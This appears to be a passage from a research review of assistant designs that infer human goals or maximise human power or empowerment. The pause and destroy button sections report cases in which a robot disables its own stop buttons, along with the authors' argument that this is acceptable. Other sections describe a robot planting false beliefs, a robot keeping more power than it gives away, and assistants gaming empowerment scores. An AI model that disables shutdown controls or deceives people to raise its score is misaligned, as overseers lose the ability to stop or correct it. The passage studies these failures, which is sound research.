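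An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommends two questions for a 10% error rate because its formula doesn't discount the time taken by the first round of questions. Under this formula, one question gives a capability of 0.984 and two give 0.988.

These calculations assume that the robot cares only about the person's current power. A robot that also values the person's later power has another reason to delay, because once it obeys, the person can no longer choose between A and B. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since otherwise the person couldn't attain either goal. An empowerment-maximising robot has no reason to ask for confirmation, because its score doesn't account for human mistakes.

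### Promises and labelled buttons

An order is useful only if the person knows how the robot will respond to it. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this in the 2025 version with a robot that can do task A or task B and a person who wants one of them and has two buttons. The robot can make a binding promise about what each button does, leave the buttons unlabelled while privately planning a response to each, or do one of the tasks without waiting.

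If the robot makes the promise and the person always presses the right button, the person can attain either goal and has 1 bit of power. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess, so each goal has a 50% chance and, with ζ = 2, the person's power is −1 bit. If the robot just does task A, one goal is certain and the other impossible, which gives 0 bits.

The robot should therefore make the promise if the person is reliable. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for a perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to any fixed policy. It is optimal for the robot to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it. They expect this to make a robot follow instructions, because promising to respond to certain words in certain ways turns those words into useful human actions.

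The metric's preference for reliable options has a drawback when the person is less reliable. With ζ = 2, labelled buttons are worth more than 0 bits only if the person presses the right one more than 71% of the time. For someone who is right 65% of the time, the metric favours a robot that picks a task itself, even though that person would get what they wanted more often by choosing than if the robot picked at random. A value of ζ closer to 1 would lower the threshold.

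Buttons can also stand for whole policies. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that labels each of a few buttons with a way it could behave for the rest of the game. The person delegates by pressing one, which binds the robot to that policy. To choose the labels, the robot can:

1. pick one possible goal at random for each button;
2. find the policy that best serves the goals assigned to each button;
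3. reassign every goal to the button whose policy serves it best;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

Suppose the robot has two buttons and can do four jobs. If each button stands for one job, the person can achieve either of two goals with certainty and has 1 bit of power. If each button instead makes the robot pick at random between two jobs, with all four jobs covered, the person can achieve any one of the four goals with a 50% chance and has 0 bits. The metric is therefore higher when each button stands for one job, even though two of the jobs are then unavailable.

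Pressing a button also gives up some later control. The robot is bound to the chosen policy, so a person who changes their mind can't cancel it unless the policy includes a response to "cancel". A designer who wants people to be able to take work back has to include that action in the game after the button press, as well as delegating at the start.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham also examine whether a robot would leave its own stop buttons working. The person has power y when the robot is active and a smaller amount x without its help. The robot can enable or disable a pause button, which the person can use repeatedly, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. Each working button adds 1 to the person's power, because being able to choose whether the robot is paused or destroyed counts as attaining a goal.

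| State of the robot | Neither button works | Pause button works | Both buttons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | y | y + 1 | y + 2 |
| Paused | – | x + 1 | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x | – | – |

The robot assumes that the person will pause it with probability p at each step and destroy it with probability q whenever possible. Enabling the pause button therefore adds 1 to the person's power at every step but subtracts y − x whenever the robot is paused. The destroy button adds another 1, but using it permanently ends the robot's help.

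In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot keeps only the pause button if p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible. Solving the paper's equations for these values gives the other regions:

| Chance of being paused, p | Buttons the robot keeps |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both if q is below roughly 1 in 1,200; otherwise only the pause button |
| About 9% to 19% | Both if q is very small; otherwise neither |
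| Above about 19% | Neither |

Including a stop button in the human action space doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave it working. The robot has more reason to disable the button if it expects the person to use it often.

The thresholds also depend on a problem with units. The 2026 paper describes the 100 and 90 as bits, but the formula in its proof treats them as numbers of attainable goals, which is how the 2025 version defines them. The difference is huge. Going from 90 to 100 goals is an increase of about 11%, while going from 90 to 100 bits multiplies the number of goals by 1,024. Recalculating the result with consistent units gives very different answers:

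| What 100 and 90 measure | What the pause button adds | When the robot keeps the pause button rather than disabling both |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | One goal | p below about 1/11 |
| Bits | One bit | p below about 1/1,000 |
| Goals | One bit, which doubles the number of goals | Always |

The first row reproduces the published simulation. The second uses the definitions in the 2026 paper, with the product of its parameters for inequality between people and inequality over time set to 1. Under those definitions, a robot whose help is worth 3 bits keeps the pause button if p is below about 14%, and each further bit of help roughly halves that limit.

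### When pausing adds no power

The robot leaves the pause button working in this model only because the list of possible goals includes having the robot paused. Suppose the designer lists only household outcomes, such as clean plates and hot tea, and pausing the robot doesn't help with any of them. The person's power is then y while the robot is active and x while it is paused, whether or not the button works. If the robot's help adds power and there is any chance that the person will press the button, the robot does better by disabling it.

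This is inferred from the model rather than stated by Heitzig and Potham, and it holds whether power is measured in bits or goals. Adding "pause" to the human action space is therefore not enough. The designer also has to count the ability to pause the robot as part of the person's power. Being able to pause could also add to that power if the running robot were getting in the person's way, for example by blocking a doorway, but the model doesn't include such cases.

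In the off-switch game, a robot can have a reason to leave its switch alone because a press is evidence that its plan is bad. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't estimate what the person wants, so it can't learn this from a press. They suggest that a robot could combine the two approaches by starting with all goals weighted equally and updating the weights as it learns about the person. Under their current metric, a designer who wants the pause button to work in every case has a reason to protect it separately.

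Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They reply that this isn't clearly undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when doing so increased human power as measured by their metric. But this reply assumes that the metric is right. If the designer left someone's reason for stopping the robot out of its list of goals, that person loses the use of the stop button.

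### Other ways to raise the score

The robot can also increase measured power by giving people false beliefs. In an example from the 2025 version, two people can each give way or push ahead, and each has one goal. Their chances of attaining it are:

| | The other gives way | The other pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Push ahead | 1 | 1/6 |

If both people have correct beliefs about each other, one pushes ahead and the other gives way, so their chances are 1 and 1/3. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will push ahead, both give way and each has a 3/4 chance. With ζ = 2 and equal weights, this deception raises their combined score from −3.32 to −1.83 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and how they behave.

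The metric can also favour withholding an action. The 2025 version gives the example of a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds one option, but taking it would reduce the person's attainable goals from 100 to one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot should provide the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would probably welcome this result, but it depends on the robot's prediction of what the person will do, as the decision about the pause button does.

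A robot might also gain more power than it gives away. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens boxes of switches, where fewer than half the switches have labels a person can read. It hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because giving the person switches they can't use would only delay opening the next box. The person gains power with every box, but the robot gains more. If the robot could translate the other labels, those switches would become useful human actions too, but in the example it can't.

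All these results depend on the human model and the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in either could lead to "wishful thinking", where a robot overestimates how much power people have. Dividing one goal into many slight variations would also distort the score. They suggest making every possible state a goal so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate list, but the result would still depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

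The paper calls for thorough independent testing of the approach and describes plans for a companion paper on calculating the metric at larger scales and testing it. The 2025 version includes one small experiment, in which a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. The possible goals were squares the person might want to reach, so the experiment didn't test orders, delegation or stop buttons.

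## Tests of assistants that infer goals from actions and speech

Someone laying a table puts out three plates, then asks a robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. Suppose the robot knows that the person wants one of twelve settings: plates alone, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, each for one to four people. Eight of these settings fit the request and six fit the three plates, but only four fit both. Because the person stopped at three plates, a table for three is also more likely than a table for four.

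*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from both actions and speech, and tests versions of it that ignore one or the other. This comparison is the most direct test of what an assistant loses when its model of a person leaves out speech.

### Listening, watching or both

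CLIPS was tested in two simulated settings, a household and a grid. In the grid, the person wants one of four coloured gems. The gems are often behind locked doors, which open with keys of the same colour. The person can move, pick up keys, unlock doors and speak. The assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors, but it can't speak.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that an instruction mentions part of it. It infers the goal as follows:

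1. It gives every possible goal the same starting probability.
2. For each goal, it works out a joint plan that follows the Boltzmann rule.
3. When the person acts, it multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that action under the goal's plan.
4. When the person speaks, it runs each plan forward and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. It then lists the commands the person could have made from a few of these steps.
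5. A language model scores how likely the person's words are as a way of expressing each command. CLIPS averages these scores over the commands and multiplies the goal's probability by the result.
6. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

The commands in step 4 are the algorithm's list of what the person could have said. CLIPS assumes that the person speaks with the same probability at every step, whatever their goal, so silence gives no evidence about the goal.

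CLIPS also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. The joint plan includes the assistant's moves, so an assistant that had stood still could infer that the person wants something that needs no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prevent this by having CLIPS update only on what the person does and says.

The results below give the average probability each version assigned to the true goal and the length of the resulting plans relative to the full version's.

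| Evidence used | Gridworld: true goal | Gridworld: plan length | Household: true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and speech | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Speech only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the version that ignored speech did only slightly better than chance in the gridworld. The 100 people who judged the same kind of problem averaged 0.67.

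The person's behaviour up to the instruction and the updating method were the same for all three versions, so the differences in results come from the evidence each version counted. The size of those differences depends on the problems, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gridworld and 25 for the household, and deliberately included ambiguous and incomplete instructions. They allowed only one instruction per gridworld problem because more would have made the goal obvious. Watching the person would have been more useful if they had walked most of the way to the gem before speaking. A simulated person carried out the rest of each task, so the plan lengths don't measure how real people would have responded to a poor assistant.

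Assistants did worse when they followed instructions literally without considering the person's goal. In tests by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, these literal assistants needed plans about 1.5 times as long in both settings. In one problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetches both, while the literal assistants don't.

People may also ask for more help than an efficient division of labour requires. An algorithm that assumes they won't could infer the wrong goal from such a request. CLIPS therefore includes a limited form of delegation in its human model. In the gridworld, it considers several possible weightings of the person's and the robot's effort. In the household, it allows for the person leaving all the remaining fetching to the robot.

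### Talking across a maze

In the CLIPS tests, the person always spoke, and some versions of the assistant ignored what they said. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) instead compared people who could send messages with people who couldn't.

One study used a version of the board game Gnomes at Night, in which two players share one token in a maze. Each player sees different walls and can move the token only where their own side is open. Only one of them can see the treasure. The players take turns moving the token one square or leaving it where it is.

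In the version with communication, people could type whatever they liked. A language model, GPT-3.5, then sorted each message into one of the nine categories that made up the planner's message set: the four directions, staying put, accepting, rejecting, asking a question, or nothing. For example, "Right and then down. First move should be right" became "right".

The planner runs 100 simulations of the game before each move. It starts with the locations of its own walls and the assumption that the person can move anywhere. If the person rejects a suggested move, the planner records that move as blocked on that square and stops considering it. A request for a particular move has much less influence, because the planner uses it only to choose between moves that score equally in its simulations.

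Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people. Each played five rounds with another person, with the talking assistant, or with a mute assistant that used the same planner. Pairs with the talking assistant needed fewer turns than pairs with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant.

The exception was a round in which a long wall cut off the treasure on one side of the board. In that round, pairs of people did much better than people with either assistant. Chen, Fried and Topcu suspect that reaching the treasure required planning several moves together, which wasn't possible when messages were reduced to single moves.

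The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the assistant listening to people rather than talking to them. The assistant sent an average of 17.6 messages per round, compared with 9.2 from its partner and about 7.3 from each player in pairs of people. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the assistant telling people about its walls.

Misunderstandings may also have reduced the benefit. In a separate test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose the right category 74% of the time. The assistant sometimes recorded walls that didn't exist in the person's maze, possibly because it misread messages or because people made mistakes. The published planner has no step for deleting recorded walls, so one misunderstood sentence could rule out a useful move for the rest of the game.

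### Signalling with moves and marks

Players can replace some of this conversation with moves. In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a silent version of the game with two computer players. Only the first player knows where the treasure is. When a wall blocks its way, it makes a small detour whose pattern indicates the move it wants from its partner. The partner works out the shortest path between the squares the first player visited, removes that path from the observed moves, and treats the remaining moves as a signal.

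Across 50 maze configurations of each of two sizes, this method's success rates were within 4–7% of those with direct communication, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It needed more steps because of the detours. Making one of each item in the office supplies game involves the same trade-off.

The computer players had an advantage that a person meeting a new assistant wouldn't have. The partner learns the code by guessing what a signal means and getting a yes or no from the first player, so the method requires some communication. The code also works only while the first player keeps using the same patterns, and an assistant could mistake a real person's wrong turn for a request.

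*Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of the game, in which people can give a richer signal than a single move. A player can take several steps before passing control to the other, and passing control is itself an action. Players can also mark a sequence of squares they want their partner to visit. The planner adds a small bonus for visiting each marked square, with the largest bonus for the last one.

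This assistant learns about the person's walls only from the moves they make. The designers chose this because interpreting language had introduced errors in the earlier experiment. A move proves that a route is open, but if the person hasn't taken a route, that is only weak evidence of a wall, since they may not have tried it.

Eighteen students each played three games with this assistant, three with one that considered only the next marked square, and three with one that followed a simple shortest-path rule. Out of 54 games per assistant, students succeeded in three more with the first assistant than with the second (5.56 percentage points) and ten more than with the third (18.52 points). Because the first gap is only three games, the advantage of longer signals over single-square ones is uncertain.

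Some participants also used the marks to show that they were trapped, marking the squares around a closed room. In the assistant's model, a mark could only mean "go here", so these marks made the surrounding squares more attractive and gave the assistant no information about the walls. The human model included the action of marking but not this meaning.

### A building assistant without speech

CLIPS checks every possible goal in turn, which is practical with four gems but not with a large set of goals. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the transparent blueprint of the house. Both the person and the assistant can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it makes the building match the blueprint more closely and loses 1 point if it makes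 the match worse.

AssistanceZero separates inferring what the person wants from deciding how to help. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, and how many more points will be scored. It also proposes actions for the assistant. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and choose the assistant's action.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had to learn both to predict and to act from the same noisy score. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few. In one comparison, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27%.

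The assistant also needs a human model to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They compared eight models with these recordings:

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
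| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitates people building alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitates people building with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitates both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitates people building alone, plus planning | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| Imitates people building with a helper, plus planning | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| Imitates both, plus planning | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
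| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actions people took. The last column is for building alone. The reward-maximising models built far more efficiently than people and predicted their actions badly. The pure imitation models predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated and they fell behind real builders. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the pace much more realistic.

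All eight models had the same actions available, so the differences come entirely from how they chose among those actions. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when paired with other human models. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the last of the eight for their main assistant.

In simulation, that human model placed or broke 245 blocks when building alone and 179 with AssistanceZero's help, or 27% fewer. AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house. With a second assistant, which learned to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert helper, the human model still placed or broke 241 blocks. This test favoured AssistanceZero, because it had trained with the same human model.

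Sixteen real people then built a house by themselves, with each of these assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and the human's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

Both computer assistants used the same actions and neither could understand a spoken request, so these ratings don't show how much speech matters. The gap between their ratings reflects how they learned. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation.

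### How breaking a block became a correction

If the assistant builds the walls too high, the person can break one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removes the others. The person has no separate action for corrections. Participants were impressed by the assistant's response.

The assistant behaves this way because of what it learned to predict. A person who can see the blueprint has little reason to break a block that belongs in the house, so when the person breaks a block, every house with a block in that position becomes less likely. The houses in the training data had regular shapes, so the assistant could also infer that the neighbouring blocks were wrong. The person had to remove the block anyway, so the correction took no extra effort.

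An assistant can thus manage without speech when people can easily undo its mistakes and their corrections show what was wrong. The building game suits this well because blocks are quick to replace and the blueprint never changes. In a kitchen, however, someone who takes a clean plate off the rack might be about to use it, and a robot that treated this as a correction could start emptying the rack.

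A person also can't communicate anything by breaking a block until there is a block to break. Someone who wants a low wall has to wait for the assistant to build it too high before correcting it, whereas with speech they could ask for one at the start. They have no way to say "leave the roof to me", and the game has no action for switching the assistant off.

Adding a microphone wouldn't be enough to change this. During the recorded sessions, the builders and their human helper could see each other's actions but couldn't otherwise communicate, so the human models had no examples from which to learn when people speak or what they say. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a version with speech, so we don't know how much it would narrow the remaining gap between their assistant and the human helper.

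### Chat messages as actions

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models by treating every chat message as an action. The person and the assistant would take turns until the person ended the conversation, and the state would be everything they had written so far. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. A language model could play the person, and another could judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

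In this setup, the human action space would consist only of speech. The assistant would be scored on the finished task rather than on how much the person liked a single reply, so it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

Later assistants use parts of this idea. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop the fixed list of goals in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new goals, revises old ones and removes any that no longer seem relevant. The proposed goals can include things the person implied but never said. The model can rank the candidates by comparing two sets of goals at a time and judging which better fits the conversation. The assistant then acts on the goals that seem likely enough.

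In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let the user take physical actions and send messages, which they divide into requests, answers, corrections and endings. Their assistant, REVOIR, compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting immediately. That comparison depends on whether the user can correct the assistant afterwards.

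Suppose a robot is 70% sure which of two pans a person wants. Fetching the right one earns 10 points, and asking first loses 1 point. If the person can't correct a mistake, fetching the likelier pan is worth 7 points on average and asking first is worth 9, so the robot should ask. If the person can say "the other one", and the mistake and correction together lose 2 points, fetching the likelier pan is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points on average, so the robot should fetch it without asking. But if the robot's model includes corrections and the person has left the kitchen, fetching is still worth only 7 points, and the robot has skipped a useful question.

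Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two versions of a task in which users ask ambiguous questions. In one, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the other, the user can accept or correct the answer. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while every other method tested needed more.

This comes unusually close to testing the effect of adding one human action and changing nothing else. But the real situation and the assistant's model of it changed together, so the test doesn't show what happens when an assistant expects a correction that never comes. Language models played all the users, and human annotators agreed with these simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

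The second test was a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. REVOIR assumes that a user always answers when asked, which would overstate the value of asking someone who is busy or has stopped reading.

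In the cooking task, the user speaks but leaves all the physical work to the assistant, so the assistant can't learn anything from watching the user. This is the reverse of the Minecraft game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave for future work tasks in which both the user and the assistant can act on the world. CLIPS had already combined physical actions and speech in 2024, but only with a short list of goals and an assistant that couldn't ask questions.

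## Tests of assistants that try to increase human control

An assistant that infers goals can fail if its list of possible goals is too long or leaves out the right one. Several groups have therefore trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without estimating what the person wants. These assistants still need a list of human actions, because influence here means how much those actions change later states.

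### Counting where random moves lead

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors around a person. One door is too small to walk through, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening one door to each place they can reach.

The Assistance via Empowerment (AvE) method adds a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment to the assistant's other rewards. Its first test uses a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, whose only action is to move. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulates 1,000 sequences of moves, assuming the person can step into any free neighbouring square, and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. A version that needs less computation measures only how spread out the end states are.

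The next table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
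| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Increases the number of end states | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Increases the spread of end states | 99%, 8.8 steps | 100%, 6.7 steps |

Goal inference was faster when it worked, but sometimes the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made progress for the rest of the trial. A person who could say "it's under that block" would have ended the deadlock, so some of AvE's advantage in these tests probably comes from the person being unable to speak.

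Spread is easier to compute than the number of end states, but the two can rank situations differently. In a corridor 11 squares long, someone who ends up equally often on each square has 11 possible end states and a variance of 10, while someone who ends up only at the two ends, equally often at each, has two end states but a variance of 25. Random disturbances also increase the spread, even though the person can't control them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes similar noise everywhere.

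A study of 20 people playing Lunar Lander used spread to estimate influence. In the game, the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player has six actions, which combine the main thruster (on or off) with the side thrusters (left, right or off). A copilot program takes the player's input and chooses what the lander does. It receives the player's last 20 actions but not the location of the flags. To measure spread, the software simulates 10 random flights from the current state and calculates the variance of the lander's final positions.

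Each person played 50 games with a copilot that earned a bonus for this spread and 50 with a copilot that didn't. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7 with the bonus, 5.55 without). They rated having enough control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The study is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it made them feel more in control. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the lander but left them less use of the side thrusters.

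When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. This may be because the score doesn't fall when the player loses control to the copilot. The random flights used to calculate the score measure where the lander could go from its current position, whoever is steering.

### Measuring the influence people use

People rarely move at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure influence under the person's actual behaviour and call it *effective empowerment*. It is the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, summed over time with less weight on later steps.

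Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment depends on how often the person takes each action. Suppose a person's only choice at each step is whether to press a working stop button. This choice has a channel capacity of 1 bit, however rarely the person presses the button. If they press it once in 1,000 steps, the effective empowerment is only about 0.011 bits per step. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore lose very little by disabling the button.

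The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates effective empowerment from recorded play:

1. It records the current state, both players' actions and a state that came later.
2. It trains a neural network to pick out the true later state from a set of recorded states, given the current state and both actions.
3. It trains another network to do the same without knowing the person's action.
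4. It rewards the assistant by the difference between the two networks' scores for the later state.

The difference estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much the person's action changed the probability of that later state. For example, if picking up an onion makes a full pot four times as likely, a later full pot contributes 2 bits.

Myers and colleagues compared ESR with AvE on harder versions of the blocked grid. With two obstacles, both eventually did about equally well, although ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten obstacles, ESR scored much higher, while AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random.

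They also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooking game. The simulated person moved around the kitchen and prepared dishes, following a policy trained by imitation. The assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The average scores were:

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Infers the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
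| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Cramped Room, AvE performed far worse than a random partner. Myers and colleagues argue that AvE tries to make every state reachable, whereas ESR concentrates on the states that the person's behaviour tends to lead to. In one Coordination Ring game, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, even though a different pot was nearly full.

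Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, J is their average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, β measures how reliably they choose, and e is about 2.72. The proof assumes that:

- the person is Boltzmann-rational;
- their possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, so that no state is more likely to matter than another;
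- every state is reachable in the long run;
- the calculation looks far enough into the future.

The result gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. If E is 0.04 and β is 2.72, the average reward is at least 0.2. If β is ten times as large, the bound drops to 0.02, although a person with a larger β chooses more reliably and would normally do better. Raising the bound doesn't guarantee a higher reward, because the reward could fall and still be above the new bound. The average covers all the goals a person might have, so someone with a particular goal could end up worse off.

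ESR has to observe the person's actions, which could be difficult outside a simulation. It also assumes that the person and the assistant share one state space. Myers and colleagues ran no tests with real people. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping. They also point out that some goals reduce a person's options. For example, a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children.

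### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a programming assistant called Empower. The assistant suggests code, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or finishes the program. After accepting or rejecting a suggestion, the programmer types some code of their own.

Empower tries to write only what the programmer was almost certain to write anyway. If one continuation is very likely, typing it gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. If several are plausible, the programmer has a real choice to make, so the assistant should stop.

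To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that followed, one *token* (a short piece of text) at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose total probability is above

2^(−η),

where η is a threshold set by the designer. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the model gives "range" a probability of 97%, the opening bracket 99% and the next token 60%. The total is 96% after the bracket and 58% after the next token. With η at 0.32, the minimum is about 80%, so the assistant learns to stop at the bracket. With η at 4, the minimum is about 6%, so the suggestion goes on.

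Ellis and colleagues show that a token's unpredictability sets an upper limit on how much influence the programmer has by typing it, so the programmer loses little when the assistant types a predictable token. But an unpredictable token can be trivial. A variable's name may be hard to guess even though it has no effect on what the program does, and the assistant still stops and makes the programmer type it.

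Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Other language models wrote these solutions and played the programmer in the simulated tests. The table gives the share of 554 new problems on which the finished program passed every test case. The last column gives the best result among the other training methods and untrained models in the published tables.

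| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained with Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its 2-point lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard error. The tables don't include a programmer working alone, so they can't show how much any of the assistants helped. The simulated programmer could type only 10 tokens in each of 50 rounds, so unlike a real programmer, it had to accept suggestions to write any program longer than 500 tokens.

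Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem with two assistants, using each for 15 minutes. They had already spent up to 25 minutes on the problem. One assistant was the Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
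| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

From these averages, each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. People preferred Empower, which interrupted them less and left less to delete, even though they accepted fewer of its suggestions. The study doesn't report whether they solved the problem faster or more often with Empower. Because Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, the study can't separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of writing less.

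The assistant in this study used an η of 4, compared with 0.32 in the main simulations. It could therefore learn to suggest continuations with a probability of only about 6%, which are far from obvious.

Empower works less well for programmers who want to delegate a decision. Suppose there are four equally likely ways to write the next function. With a minimum probability of 80%, the assistant stops before choosing one, even if the programmer doesn't care which it picks and would like it to continue. With a minimum of 6%, it may write one of the four even for programmers who wanted to choose. The designer's setting determines how much is delegated, and the programmer can't change it for a particular function.

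A programmer could type "write whichever version you like" as a comment, but the assistant has learned to continue programs, not to treat comments as permission to decide. A separate "you decide" action could lower the minimum probability for one suggestion, but Ellis and colleagues didn't test this. Du and colleagues raise a similar question about a person facing a blocked hallway. A robot could clear a path or carry the person through, and either might be appropriate. AvE rewards clearing the path, and the person has no action for asking to be carried.

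### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that counts only one person's actions has no reason to protect anyone else's control. Yang and colleagues studied this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids. The user and bystander can move but can't shift boxes. They can reach their goals without competing and can stand on the same goal square.

The assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating each of the user's possible next moves, followed by random moves from everyone. It then measures how much the user's position after three steps depends on that first move. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in training.

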